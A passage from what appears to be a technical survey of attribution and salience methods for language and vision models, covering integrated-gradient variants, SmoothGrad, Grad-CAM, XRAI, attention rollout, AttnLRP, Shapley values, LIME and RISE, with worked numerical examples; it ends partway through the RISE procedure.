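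*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) addresses this with a path that stays closer to real words. The method starts at the actual word and takes the next point from among its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. It then adjusts the neighbour's vector so that every entry lies between the word's value and the baseline's, because the sum needs each entry to move in only one direction. Suppose the word is (4, 2), the baseline is (0, 0) and the neighbour is (3, 3). The first entry can stay, but the second is outside the range from 0 to 2. With 10 steps, the method replaces it with 2 − 2/10 = 1.8, and the path goes through (3, 1.8). The search then continues from the neighbour.

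The adjusted points are closer to words but still don't match them exactly. For the model DistilBERT on short film reviews, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to about 0.23. Sanyal and Ren also replaced the top 20% of words with zero padding and measured the change in the log-probability of the predicted class. It fell more than with integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

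Whether closeness to real words caused the improvement is less clear. When Sanyal and Ren picked the next point on the path at random from the whole vocabulary, the result for DistilBERT on long film reviews was −0.834, compared with −0.446 for integrated gradients and −0.878 for their best version. So most of the gain on that dataset didn't depend on finding similar words. Across all the models and datasets, distance to real words correlated only weakly with the test result, at 0.32 on average.

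More steps normally make the sum more precise, but in this method they add stops and change the path, and Sanyal and Ren found that the completeness error grew. To reduce the error, they inserted midpoints between the existing stops. With 30 steps, three rounds of this reduced it from 4.9% to 1.9%.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* points out that moving all the words from the baseline at once can produce a sentence with a different meaning. Its method moves one word at a time and keeps the others fixed. This requires a separate path for each word, and the word scores no longer add up to the difference in target score between the original sentence and a fully masked one. By completeness, each word's score equals the drop in the target score when only that word is masked. Two forward passes would give the same word score without gradients, so the path adds only a breakdown of that score by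 embedding entry.

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) revised the discretized path again in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* and reported better results on almost all their measures for sentiment classification and question answering.

### Paths through images

Along a straight path from a black image to a photograph, the image gradually brightens, with every pixel changing at the same relative speed. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) introduced blur integrated gradients, which instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. The user doesn't have to choose a baseline, but must set a maximum blur strong enough to remove the information in the image.

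The argument for this path is that blurring only destroys features, whereas mixing a photograph with noise can create new ones, so the map may mark evidence that was never in the picture. Xu and colleagues found these false marks around a starfish when they used a noise baseline. The path also shows at what level of detail the score rises. For example, the network recognised a steel arch bridge at a coarser scale than it did a Maltese dog.

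In one case Xu and colleagues checked a map against the model's behaviour. A network had correctly classified a container as eggnog. Only the blur method marked the packaging label, while integrated gradients and another method marked the top. They found that the network classified containers of similar shape and colour, but without the label, as water jugs. This supports the blur map, though it is a single example.

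Blurring loses some information about colour because even a very blurred picture keeps its average colour, so the method can't attribute the prediction to that colour. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards shape. For a picture of a baboon, a greyscale baseline brought out the pink face, while the blur map emphasised the outline. The measured gains were also small. On ordinary photographs, the AUC for matching human-drawn boxes was 0.738 with blurring, compared with 0.729 for the average of black and white baselines.

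Guided integrated gradients, from Kapishnikov and colleagues, uses the model's gradients to choose the path. At each step, it moves only the 10% of pixels with the smallest gradients among those that have not yet reached their final values. Irrelevant pixels can then move while their gradients are low, so they collect little score. As in the x₁x₂ example, the order of the moves affects which features get the credit.

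On ordinary photographs with Inception, this path raised the AUC from 0.655 to 0.712, though methods that rank whole regions scored higher. On the retina scans, it scored 0.619, much worse than the straight path's 0.833. Kapishnikov and colleagues then forced the path back to the straight line at 20 anchor points, which raised the AUC on the scans to 0.863 but slightly lowered it on the photographs.

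Guided integrated gradients also can't compute the steps for a single image in parallel, because each step depends on the gradients from the one before. The path can be much longer than the straight line and pass through unnatural images in which some pixels have reached their final values while others are still black. The scores still satisfy completeness, but two models' maps may be computed along different paths even when the image and baseline are the same.

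In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) return to a path that doesn't depend on the model. They decompose the difference between the photograph and the baseline into patterns with singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, and add the strongest patterns first. Large shapes therefore tend to appear before texture and noise. The method needs only one decomposition per image and lets the user choose the baseline, so the problems of a black baseline remain. Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps, but they caution that their path is optimal only for reconstructing the image, which doesn't guarantee faithful scores. They add that the straight path doesn't guarantee them either.

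## Smoothing, regions and patches in image salience

A raw gradient map of a photograph usually looks like speckle with a rough outline of the object. Blur integrated gradients and guided integrated gradients reduce the speckle by changing the path from the baseline. Other methods average many maps, alter the backward pass or score areas larger than a pixel. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of small square patches, so they have a built-in unit larger than a pixel.

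### Why pixel gradients look like noise

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, considered several explanations for the speckle. It could be accurate, if the network depends on scattered pixels. Saturation could also make the gradient a poor measure of importance. They themselves suggested that the gradient changes so quickly between nearly identical images that its value at any one of them is largely accidental.

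To test this, they moved a photograph a tiny distance towards a noisy copy that looked the same to a person, and plotted one pixel's three gradient values along the way. The network classified every image on the path correctly, but the gradient values swung widely, even relative to the largest gradient in the image.

A function of one variable can behave the same way. The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(200x) stays within 0.01 of the line f = x, but its gradient, 1 + 2 cos(200x), swings between −1 and 3. Where the gradient is negative, raising x lowers f, but only over a tiny step.

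Depth seems to make the problem worse. According to *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), gradients in plain deep networks look more like white noise as the number of layers grows. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, greatly reduce the effect. That analysis covers untrained networks, so it is only indirect evidence about a trained classifier. Smilkov and colleagues also called their explanation a conjecture, and a speckled map could still be faithful.

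### SmoothGrad

If the gradient at one image is partly accidental, an average over similar images should be more informative. SmoothGrad computes

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ)

where M is the ordinary gradient map, n is the number of copies and each εₖ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The method needs only the image and the model's gradients:

1. Add random noise to every pixel of the image.
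2. Compute the gradient of the target score at the noisy copy.
3. Repeat n times and average the maps.

Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, or roughly 25 to 50 on a scale from 0 to 255. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, but 50 copies take 50 backward passes instead of one.

In the example above, with σ = 0.1, the average of 50 gradients will typically be within about 0.2 of 1, the slope of the underlying line. The software has to average the gradients before taking absolute values, or the swings don't cancel and the average settles near 1.4. A variant, VarGrad, scores each pixel by the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean, so it measures the fluctuation that SmoothGrad removes.

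The evidence for SmoothGrad in the original paper is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found its maps more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. This makes the maps more plausible but doesn't show that they are more faithful. SmoothGrad also averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the model may behave differently on these than on the original. The method still measures sensitivity, so an important pixel scores near zero if the function is flat across the whole neighbourhood.

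Some of the apparent noise comes from how the map is displayed. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and scaling the colours to fit them can leave the map almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues capped the values at the 99th percentile.

### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation produces sharper maps by discarding part of the gradient. Many convolutional networks, which detect patterns by sliding small filters across an image, contain ReLU layers. A ReLU keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. In ordinary backpropagation, it lets a gradient through only where its input was positive. The older deconvolution method of Zeiler and Fergus ignores the input and lets through only positive gradients. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which lets a gradient through only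 where both the input and the gradient are positive.

| ReLU's input | Gradient arriving from above | Backpropagation | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method takes an image and a target (a class score or a single neuron) and returns a value for each colour channel of each pixel. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see which parts of an image activate a neuron, and they acknowledged that the result is not a true gradient. The third row shows that the map omits a path through which this neuron lowers the target score.

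Sharp maps from guided backpropagation can be misleading. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) applied the method to a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical. Smilkov and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation separated classes less well than the other methods they compared and often failed on uniform backgrounds. A crisp outline may therefore reflect the edges in the photograph more than the evidence for a class. Experiments that randomise a network's weights also support this interpretation.

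### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM gives up fine detail in order to distinguish between classes. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a set of feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording where in the image the layer detected a pattern. Late layers have coarse grids, but their patterns are closer to whole object parts. Grad-CAM scores the cells of such a grid instead of the pixels:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S_c/∂Aₖ(i, j)

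L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j))

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), S_c is the logit of class c, and Z is the number of cells. The method works as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and store the feature maps of a late layer, usually the last convolutional one.
2. Compute the gradient of the logit with respect to every cell.
3. Average the gradients within each feature map to get its weight αₖ.
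4. Add up the weighted feature maps and replace negative totals with zero.
5. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the image.

Suppose two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 5 gets 2 − 1 = 1. A cell where their values are 1 and 6 gets 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, which is set to 0, so the final map can't show evidence against the class.

Averaging the gradients assumes that a pattern matters equally wherever it appears. This assumption holds exactly for ResNet-50, because the network averages its last feature maps and passes the averages to one linear layer. The weights αₖ are therefore proportional to that layer's weights for the class. VGG-16 has several more layers after its last feature maps, so the average is an approximation for that network.

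Many current image models produce a final grid of 7 by 7 cells from an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, so a Grad-CAM map of all 50,176 pixels is computed from 49 numbers. Before interpolation, every pixel in a block has the same value. Interpolation blends neighbouring blocks into smooth contours but adds no information, so the fine outlines of the map are meaningless, and any match with the edge of an object, such as a dog's ear, is a coincidence.

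VGG-16's last convolutional layer has a finer grid of 14 by 14, with blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. But a cell also responds to pixels outside its block, because each convolution draws on neighbouring cells. In the greyhound example, where Grad-CAM marked only the book, the cells over the book may have responded partly to the dog beside it. An earlier layer gives a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps distinguish less well between classes.

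The Grad-CAM paper tested the method on VGG-16 by drawing a box around the largest bright area of the heatmap and comparing it with the object's true position. The error was 56.5%, against 61.1% for boxes based on plain gradients. Grad-CAM was therefore somewhat better at finding objects, but finding the object shows what the network used only if the network relied on the object itself.

To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the stretched map by a guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. The result, Guided Grad-CAM, can highlight the stripes of a tiger cat while leaving out a dog in the same picture. However, all its fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, so only the choice of area clearly depends on the class.

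### XRAI

XRAI also scores areas, but it takes their shapes from the photograph. In *XRAI*, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) began by showing that integrated gradients can give misleading scores to single pixels. They built artificial two-pixel functions that peak when both pixels equal 127 and fall sharply if either changes. Both pixels are equally important at the peak, yet integrated gradients sometimes scored one of them zero, because the scores also depend on the function's behavior far from the peak. Sums over larger areas looked more reliable. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the individual pixel scores for "cat" had mixed signs, but they summed to a positive total around the cat and a negative one around the dog.

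The method takes an image and a model with gradients, and ranks regions in these steps:

1. Divide the image into regions of similar colour, six times over with different size settings, so that the regions overlap. Drop those under 20 pixels and widen the rest by 5 pixels to include their edges.
2. Compute integrated gradients from a black and a white baseline.
3. Find the region with the highest total score per pixel and add it to the map.
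4. Repeat, counting only pixels not yet in the map, until the map covers the image or no regions remain.

XRAI ranks regions by the order in which they enter the map. Take a region of 100 pixels with a total score of 5 and another of 10 pixels with a total of 2. (XRAI would drop the second for being too small, but its size keeps the arithmetic simple.) Their densities are 5/100 = 0.05 and 2/10 = 0.2, so the smaller region comes first even though its total is lower. If it lies inside the larger one, the remaining 90 pixels have a total of 3, and the larger region's density falls to about 0.033.

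The ranking therefore favours small areas with concentrated scores, and a large area with weak scores can rank low even if it contributes more in total. Combining black and white baselines can still leave mid-grey pixels with little or no score.

XRAI's maps often trace objects neatly, but the outlines come from the colour segmentation, which doesn't need a model. The regions can also hide detail within them. *Predicting Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) describes another problem. Its model predicts whether people will think they can tap a given element on a phone screen. When a label next to a button is highlighted, the label influenced the prediction about the button, but users can easily think the highlight means the label itself is tappable. The paper also warns against comparing XRAI's values between images.

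### Patches as tokens

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, turns each one into an embedding, and then processes the embeddings much as a language model processes tokens. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches P pixels wide, has HW/P² patches. For a 224 × 224 image, the common model ViT-B/16 has 224 × 224/16² = 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid. It also adds a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the patches and that the model uses to make its final prediction.

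Image salience then becomes almost the same task as token salience. Each patch has a gradient vector, which the software can reduce to one score in the same ways. It can also still score individual pixels. For gradient times input, the pixel scores in a patch add up exactly to the score of the patch's embedding before the model adds a position vector. That embedding is e = Wp, where p lists the patch's pixel values and W is a matrix of learned weights. If g is the gradient with respect to e, the chain rule gives Wᵀg as the gradient with respect to the pixels. The pixel scores therefore add up to (Wᵀg) · p = g · (Wp) = g · e, which is the embedding's score.

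Patches don't remove the noise, however. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) found pronounced gradient noise in vision transformers but no visible noise in language models. In its tests, neither SmoothGrad nor integrated gradients solved the problem for large transformers.

### Attention rollout

By the last layer of a transformer, the token vectors have already mixed, so the attention weights there are a poor guide to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, addressed this with attention rollout, which traces the mixing back to the first layer:

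Aₗ = 0.5Wₗ + 0.5I

Rₗ = AₗRₗ₋₁, with R₀ = I

Wₗ is the matrix of attention weights in layer l, averaged over the layer's attention heads. The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, which carries each token's own vector forward. After the last layer, the class token's row of R gives one score per patch.

For example, suppose that in layer 1 patch p attends only to patch q, while q and the class token attend only to themselves. In layer 2 the class token attends only to p. The last layer's weights alone give p a score of 1 and q a score of 0. Rollout also accounts for the half of p's vector that came from q. The class token's new row is half its own earlier row plus half of p's, so p and q each score 0.25 and the class token scores 0.5.

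Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text with a small transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown token and measured how much the probability of the correct class changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. They also tested a DistilBERT model for film reviews, this time comparing the scores with input gradients, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and only 0.13 for rollout. Rollout's success on the first task may therefore not carry over to others.

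Attention weights describe how much one token takes from another, but not what the transferred vector contains or what the feed-forward layers do with it afterwards. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of propagation through attention, not of how the model's hidden vectors change. Rollout also simplifies the residual connection by giving it a fixed half share.

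For image classifiers, rollout's most serious omission is that its recursion doesn't use the target score. As *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes, the map is the same whichever class has the highest logit, so rollout can't explain why a model chose "cat" over "dog". Its scores are also never negative, so it can't show evidence against a class.

### Passing relevance back through attention

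AttnLRP starts from the target score and covers the feed-forward layers as well. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which treats the target score as a quantity of relevance and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, from the output back to the image. For a linear layer, input i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢxᵢRⱼ/(zⱼ + ε)

where zⱼ is output j, Rⱼ is its relevance, and the small number ε prevents division by zero. Suppose an output of 5 comes from 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 and has a relevance of 10. The first input receives 10 × 6/5 = 12 and the second 10 × (−1)/5 = −2, so the total is still 10. In vision transformers, AttnLRP replaces this rule with a variant that reduces the noise.

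Attention needs further rules because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. The model first multiplies queries by keys to get attention logits, then applies softmax to turn these into weights, and finally multiplies the weights by value vectors. AttnLRP goes through the same operations in reverse:

1. It splits the relevance of each product of a weight and a value equally between the two.
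2. It passes the weights' share back through softmax using a linear approximation.
3. It splits the relevance of the attention logits equally between queries and keys.
4. It uses the linear rule to carry all three shares back to the layer's input.

The equal split corrects the double counting in the earlier example, where gradient times input gave 360 for a product of 180. Each factor receives 90, and because both factors depend on the same input, that input gets 180.

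For softmax, the rule is Rᵢ = xᵢ(Rᵢ′ − sᵢΣⱼRⱼ′), where xᵢ is an attention logit, sᵢ is the resulting weight and R′ is the relevance arriving from above. Logits of 1 and 0, for example, give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the arriving relevance is 5 and 1, the first logit receives 5 − 0.73 × 6 ≈ 0.6 and the second receives 0. The other 5.4 goes to a bias term, the part that the approximation can't assign to either logit, so the patch scores need not add up to the target score. Achtibat and colleagues defend assigning relevance to the bias term by pointing out that softmax gives non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, and that stricter rules can be numerically unstable.

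Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants, so all the relevance flows through the values. Their map can't show that a patch mattered because it directed attention elsewhere, whereas AttnLRP's can. AttnLRP takes about as much compute as one backward pass, but it needs a suitable rule for every operation in the model.

### Which methods suit which architectures

| Method | Requirement | Where it applies |
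|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Pixel gradients | All the image models here |
| Guided backpropagation | ReLU layers | Many convolutional networks, but not the original ViT |
| Grad-CAM | A grid of late features | Convolutional networks and, with adjustments, transformers |
| XRAI | Pixel gradients and a segmentation | All the image models here |
| Attention rollout | Attention between all tokens, and a class token | Plain ViTs |
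| AttnLRP | A rule for every operation | Plain ViTs and several families of language models |

Many newer transformers modify the plain ViT design. Swin limits attention to small windows and merges patches between stages, PVT shrinks the grid before computing attention, and EfficientViT replaces softmax with a linear operation that needs less compute. None of them has a class token from which to read a rollout map, and AttnLRP's published rules don't cover them either. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark across architectures, used rollout and AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16.

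Even on a plain ViT, Grad-CAM would produce a blank map if applied to the final patch vectors. The classifier uses only the class token, so those vectors have a gradient of zero. Nishankar and colleagues instead used the vectors entering the last block, arranged as a grid. Two maps labelled "Grad-CAM" may come from different methods. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of ViT adaptations, found that several apply gradients directly to attention weights and never compute Grad-CAM's averaged channel weights. Some descriptions also omit whether the method averages over heads or tokens.

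Recent variants of rollout reintroduce gradients. *GMAR* (2025) uses them to weight the attention heads instead of averaging all heads equally. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) compute a separate rollout for each head and keep only the values well above that head's mean. Their class-specific version first multiplies the attention weights by their gradients. On photographs of Mexican buildings, they deleted the highest-scored parts first and measured the area under the model's confidence curve, where lower is better. The class-specific version scored 0.282, against 0.315 for AttnLRP and 0.345 for ordinary rollout. The standard deviations were between 0.147 and 0.190, so the ranking may well differ from image to image. The method also links heads with the same number in successive layers, although the model mixes the heads' outputs between those layers.

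In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) reduce the attention and downsampling steps of newer architectures to four kinds of operation, each with its own relevance rule: linear maps, products, normalisation or gating, and rearrangement. Swin's patch merging, for example, joins four neighbouring vectors and applies a linear map, so it needs no rule of its own. They also found that using raw gradients wherever AttnLRP lacks a rule made the total relevance collapse to zero or grow several times too large. This fits the earlier result that gradient times input nearly vanishes across layer normalisation. The faulty maps still peaked on the object, so testing location alone would not have revealed the problem.

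On EfficientViT, HiLRP's highest-scored pixel fell on the object in 97% of cases, compared with 55% for Grad-CAM. This is weak evidence of faithfulness because, as *HiLRP* notes, always picking a fixed spot in the centre of the image does very well on such tests. The two Nishankar papers explain Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT differently. *HiLRP* attributes it to a missing final feature grid, but the benchmark paper reports finding a 7 by 7 grid. The benchmark paper instead attributes the failure to linear attention, which spreads information so evenly across the cells that the grid no longer shows where the object is.

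## Scores from removing parts of the input

Most of the methods so far need gradients or other access to a model's internals. Perturbation methods remove parts of the input and run the model again, so they need only its outputs. They work on models of any architecture, including those a developer can only query over the internet, provided the model returns a numeric score.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by three choices: how they remove part of the input, which output they measure, and how they turn the results into scores. Occlusion, Shapley values, LIME and RISE can remove parts in the same way and measure the same output but produce different maps.

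### Two words and four outputs

Suppose a film review reads only "not bad", and the target score is a classifier's probability for the positive class. With two words there are four versions of the review (the numbers are invented):

| Words kept | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.8 |
| not | 0.3 |
| bad | 0.1 |
| neither | 0.5 |

Occlusion removes one part of the input at a time and scores that part by how much the target output falls. Removing "not" leaves "bad" and lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.1, so "not" scores 0.7. Removing "bad" leaves "not" and lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.3, so "bad" scores 0.5. The two scores add up to 1.2, although the whole review raises the probability by only 0.3 over an empty one.

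A Shapley value averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added to an empty review. If "not" comes first, it moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.3, an effect of −0.2. If it comes second, it moves the probability from 0.1 to 0.8, an effect of 0.7. The average is 0.25. For "bad", the effects are −0.4 and 0.5, which average 0.05. These scores satisfy completeness, since 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.8 − 0.5.

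A third method fits a linear model that predicts the probability based on which words are present. If all four versions count equally, each word's weight is the average output with the word minus the average without it. The weights are 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25 for "not" and 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05 for "bad", the same as the Shapley values.

Both pairs of scores are correct. Occlusion measures the effect of deleting one word from the full review, while Shapley values divide the review's total effect among its words.

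Neither pair shows that the words act together. The linear model predicts 0.575 for the full review instead of 0.8, and it is also off by 0.225 on each of the other three versions. It has no term for the interaction, the extra effect of having both words, which is 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.9. A map with one score per word cannot show this interaction either.

Suppose a second classifier returns 0.8 for both words, 0.75 for "not", 0.55 for "bad" and 0.5 for neither. Each word now has a fixed effect regardless of the other, but the Shapley values are again 0.25 and 0.05. The two classifiers therefore get identical Shapley maps, even though only the first treats "not bad" as a phrase. Occlusion does distinguish them, because it gives 0.25 and 0.05 only for the second classifier. If exact occlusion scores and Shapley values differ for the same target score and the same way of removing words,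 the words must interact.

### Occlusion on longer inputs

Occlusion needs one run of the model per part, plus one for the full input. For images, each part is usually a square window that slides across the image, as in Zeiler and Fergus's maps. When windows overlap, Captum scores each pixel by averaging the output changes from the windows that cover it. The window size affects the map, since a small window may hide too little of an object to change the output, while a large one makes the map less precise about location.

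Removing one word at a time can miss repeated evidence. If a review contains both "great" and "wonderful", and either word alone keeps the probability at 0.9, removing just one doesn't change the probability, so both score zero. If the probability without either word is 0.5, their Shapley values are 0.2 each.

### Shapley values and SHAP

For an input with d parts, the Shapley value of part i is

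φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where S runs over all sets of the other parts and f(S) is the target score with only those parts present. The first factor is the share of orderings in which exactly the parts in S come before i. The earlier calculation for min(x₁, x₂), which averaged over the two orders of change, was a Shapley value too.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating these values. They proved that, for a fixed way of removing parts, Shapley values are the only explanation that adds up one effect per part and has three properties. The scores must account for the whole output, an absent part must score zero, and a part's score must not fall if the model changes so that the part adds at least as much in every combination. The proof doesn't specify how to remove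 a part. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the model's average output over the values that the missing parts could take, given the parts that remain. That average is hard to compute, so practical versions often assume that the parts are independent or insert an average value.

Exact Shapley values require a run for every subset, so ten words need 1,024 runs and 30 words need more than a billion. One shortcut is to average over a random sample of orderings. Another, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear model to a sample of subsets. A subset that keeps k of the d parts gets the weight

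(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of subsets of that size. With ten words, a subset that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, while one that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014. The full and the empty input have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match both exactly. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that regression with these weights estimated Shapley values much more accurately than sampled orderings did. Its tests used two decision trees, one over ten features and one that used three features out of 100.

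Shapley values and the equally weighted fit agree for two words but can differ for longer inputs. For example, if a model returns 1 for a three-word phrase and 0 whenever any word is missing, each word has a Shapley value of 1/3. The equally weighted fit gives each word 1/4, so the total is 0.75 instead of 1.

LIT offers Kernel SHAP only for tabular data. For text, its perturbation method is LIME.

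### LIME for text

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It approximates the model near one input with a linear model and uses the linear model's weights as salience scores. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out the default procedure of the original software:

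1. List the d distinct words of the text. Pick a random number from 1 to d and delete that many randomly chosen words, including every copy of each. Repeat this to get 5,000 shortened texts.
2. Run the model on each shortened text and record the target score.
3. Weight each shortened text by its closeness to the original, exp(−D²/2ν²). Here D is 1 minus the square root of the fraction of distinct words kept, and ν is the kernel width, 0.25 by default.
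4. Fit a linear model that predicts the target score from which words are present, so that errors on heavily weighted texts count for more.
5. Read off the weight of each word as its score.

At the default width, LIME gives a weight of 0.98 to a text missing a tenth of its words, 0.50 to one missing half, and 0.02 to one missing nine tenths. Its scores therefore depend on texts missing many words as well as on those missing only one.

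Because the software deletes all copies of a word together, it can't show whether one occurrence of "good" mattered more than another. LIT instead drops or masks tokens, so a word that the model splits into pieces counts as several parts. Ribeiro and colleagues also limited the explanation to K words, selected by a preliminary fit. A word without colour in such a map may therefore have had a small effect but not been selected.

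In an early application of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. In the post they examined, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The training data supported these scores, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that on linear models and small decision trees, LIME with enough samples gives large weights to the words that decide the output. For neural networks, the evidence on LIME's precision comes from experiments.

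### What changes a LIME map

**Kernel width.** In the "not bad" example, the width alone can turn occlusion scores into Shapley values. The table shows the fitted weights when the fit uses each of the four versions once:

| Kernel width ν | Score of "not" | Score of "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Very large | 0.25 | 0.05 |

At a width of 0.25, the empty review has a weight of 0.0003. It has almost no effect on the linear model, which passes through the other three outputs and so gives the occlusion scores. A very large width weights all four versions equally. In longer texts, the default width doesn't reduce to occlusion, because versions with half their words removed still get substantial weight.

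Changing the width can even reverse the sign of a word's score. In one review that Mardaoui and Garreau studied, "came" had a negative score at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They knew of no principled way to choose the width. The software multiplies the distance by 100, so its default width of 25 corresponds to 0.25 here.

**Replacement token.** The model may respond differently when a word is deleted than when it is replaced with a mask token. Suppose two mask tokens give a probability of 0.7, where the empty review gave 0.5, and the other three outputs stay the same. The equally weighted scores become 0.15 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad", so "bad" now appears to count slightly against the positive class. Occlusion scores don't change, because occlusion never uses the output with both words masked. Texts with many words missing are also off-distribution, whichever replacement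 the user chooses.

**Number of samples and random seed.** LIME fits its linear model to a random selection of the possible texts, and the seed determines which ones. With very few samples, this selection can affect the scores more than the behavior of the model being explained. If the sample contains the full review, "not" alone and the empty review, the linear model fits all three exactly and scores "not" at −0.2 and "bad" at 0.5. If it contains "bad" alone instead of "not" alone, "not" scores 0.7 and "bad" scores −0.4.

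Keeping or removing each word of a two-word text gives only four versions, so 5,000 samples will cover them all, but a text with 30 distinct words has over a billion. PAIR warns that LIME can be noisy on longer inputs and suggests more samples. Quadrupling the number of samples roughly halves the random variation. Running LIME with several seeds shows how much of a map is due to chance.

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores approach fixed values as the number of samples grows, but the number of samples their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with e^(10/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width, the second factor is e¹⁶⁰. This bound is far too pessimistic to be a practical guide, but it indicates that LIME is less stable with long texts and narrow kernels. More samples also can't correct a poor choice of width or replacement,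 because the fixed values depend on both.

### LIME for images

For an image, LIME scores superpixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels. The procedure changes as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels.
2. Switch a random set of them off by painting them grey or filling them with an average colour.
3. Run the model on each altered image.
4. Weight the altered images by closeness, fit a linear model to which superpixels are on, and use its weights as the scores.

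*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) used the software's defaults of 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. Every pixel in a superpixel gets the same score, so the boundaries in the map come from the segmentation, as they do in XRAI. Ribeiro and colleagues often displayed only the superpixels with positive weights, which hid any evidence against the class.

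The regions LIME marks as relevant can depend strongly on the segmentation algorithm. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) found this by comparing four algorithms on biological images. LIME's regions matched those marked by people best with Compact-Watershed and least well with Quick-Shift, LIME's default. Agreement with people measures plausibility, but the variation is a problem regardless, because the classifier did not change.

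Noise and partly hidden objects can also lead to poor superpixels, according to *LIMEcraft* (2021), which lets users draw the regions by hand. This avoids a region that is half ear and half background, but the map can then distinguish only between the regions the user drew.

A classifier may mistake grey regions for evidence. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give the example of an oval piece of a picture on a plain background, which a classifier may take for a balloon. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* replaces the grey with content from an image generator. The altered pictures look more realistic, but the scores then also depend on what the generator generates.

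Switching superpixels on and off can't explain some predictions, however the image is divided. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" based on the colour of the whole picture.

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that LIME's image scores also converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows. They found that these values are similar to integrated gradients summed over each superpixel. Agreement between LIME and integrated gradients is therefore weaker evidence for either than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

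### RISE

RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, needs no superpixels. It hides random parts of the image and scores each pixel by the average target score of the images in which that pixel was visible:

1. Make a random 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, with equal chances of each.
2. Enlarge it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, then crop it at a random position, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time.
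3. Multiply the image by this mask and run the model.
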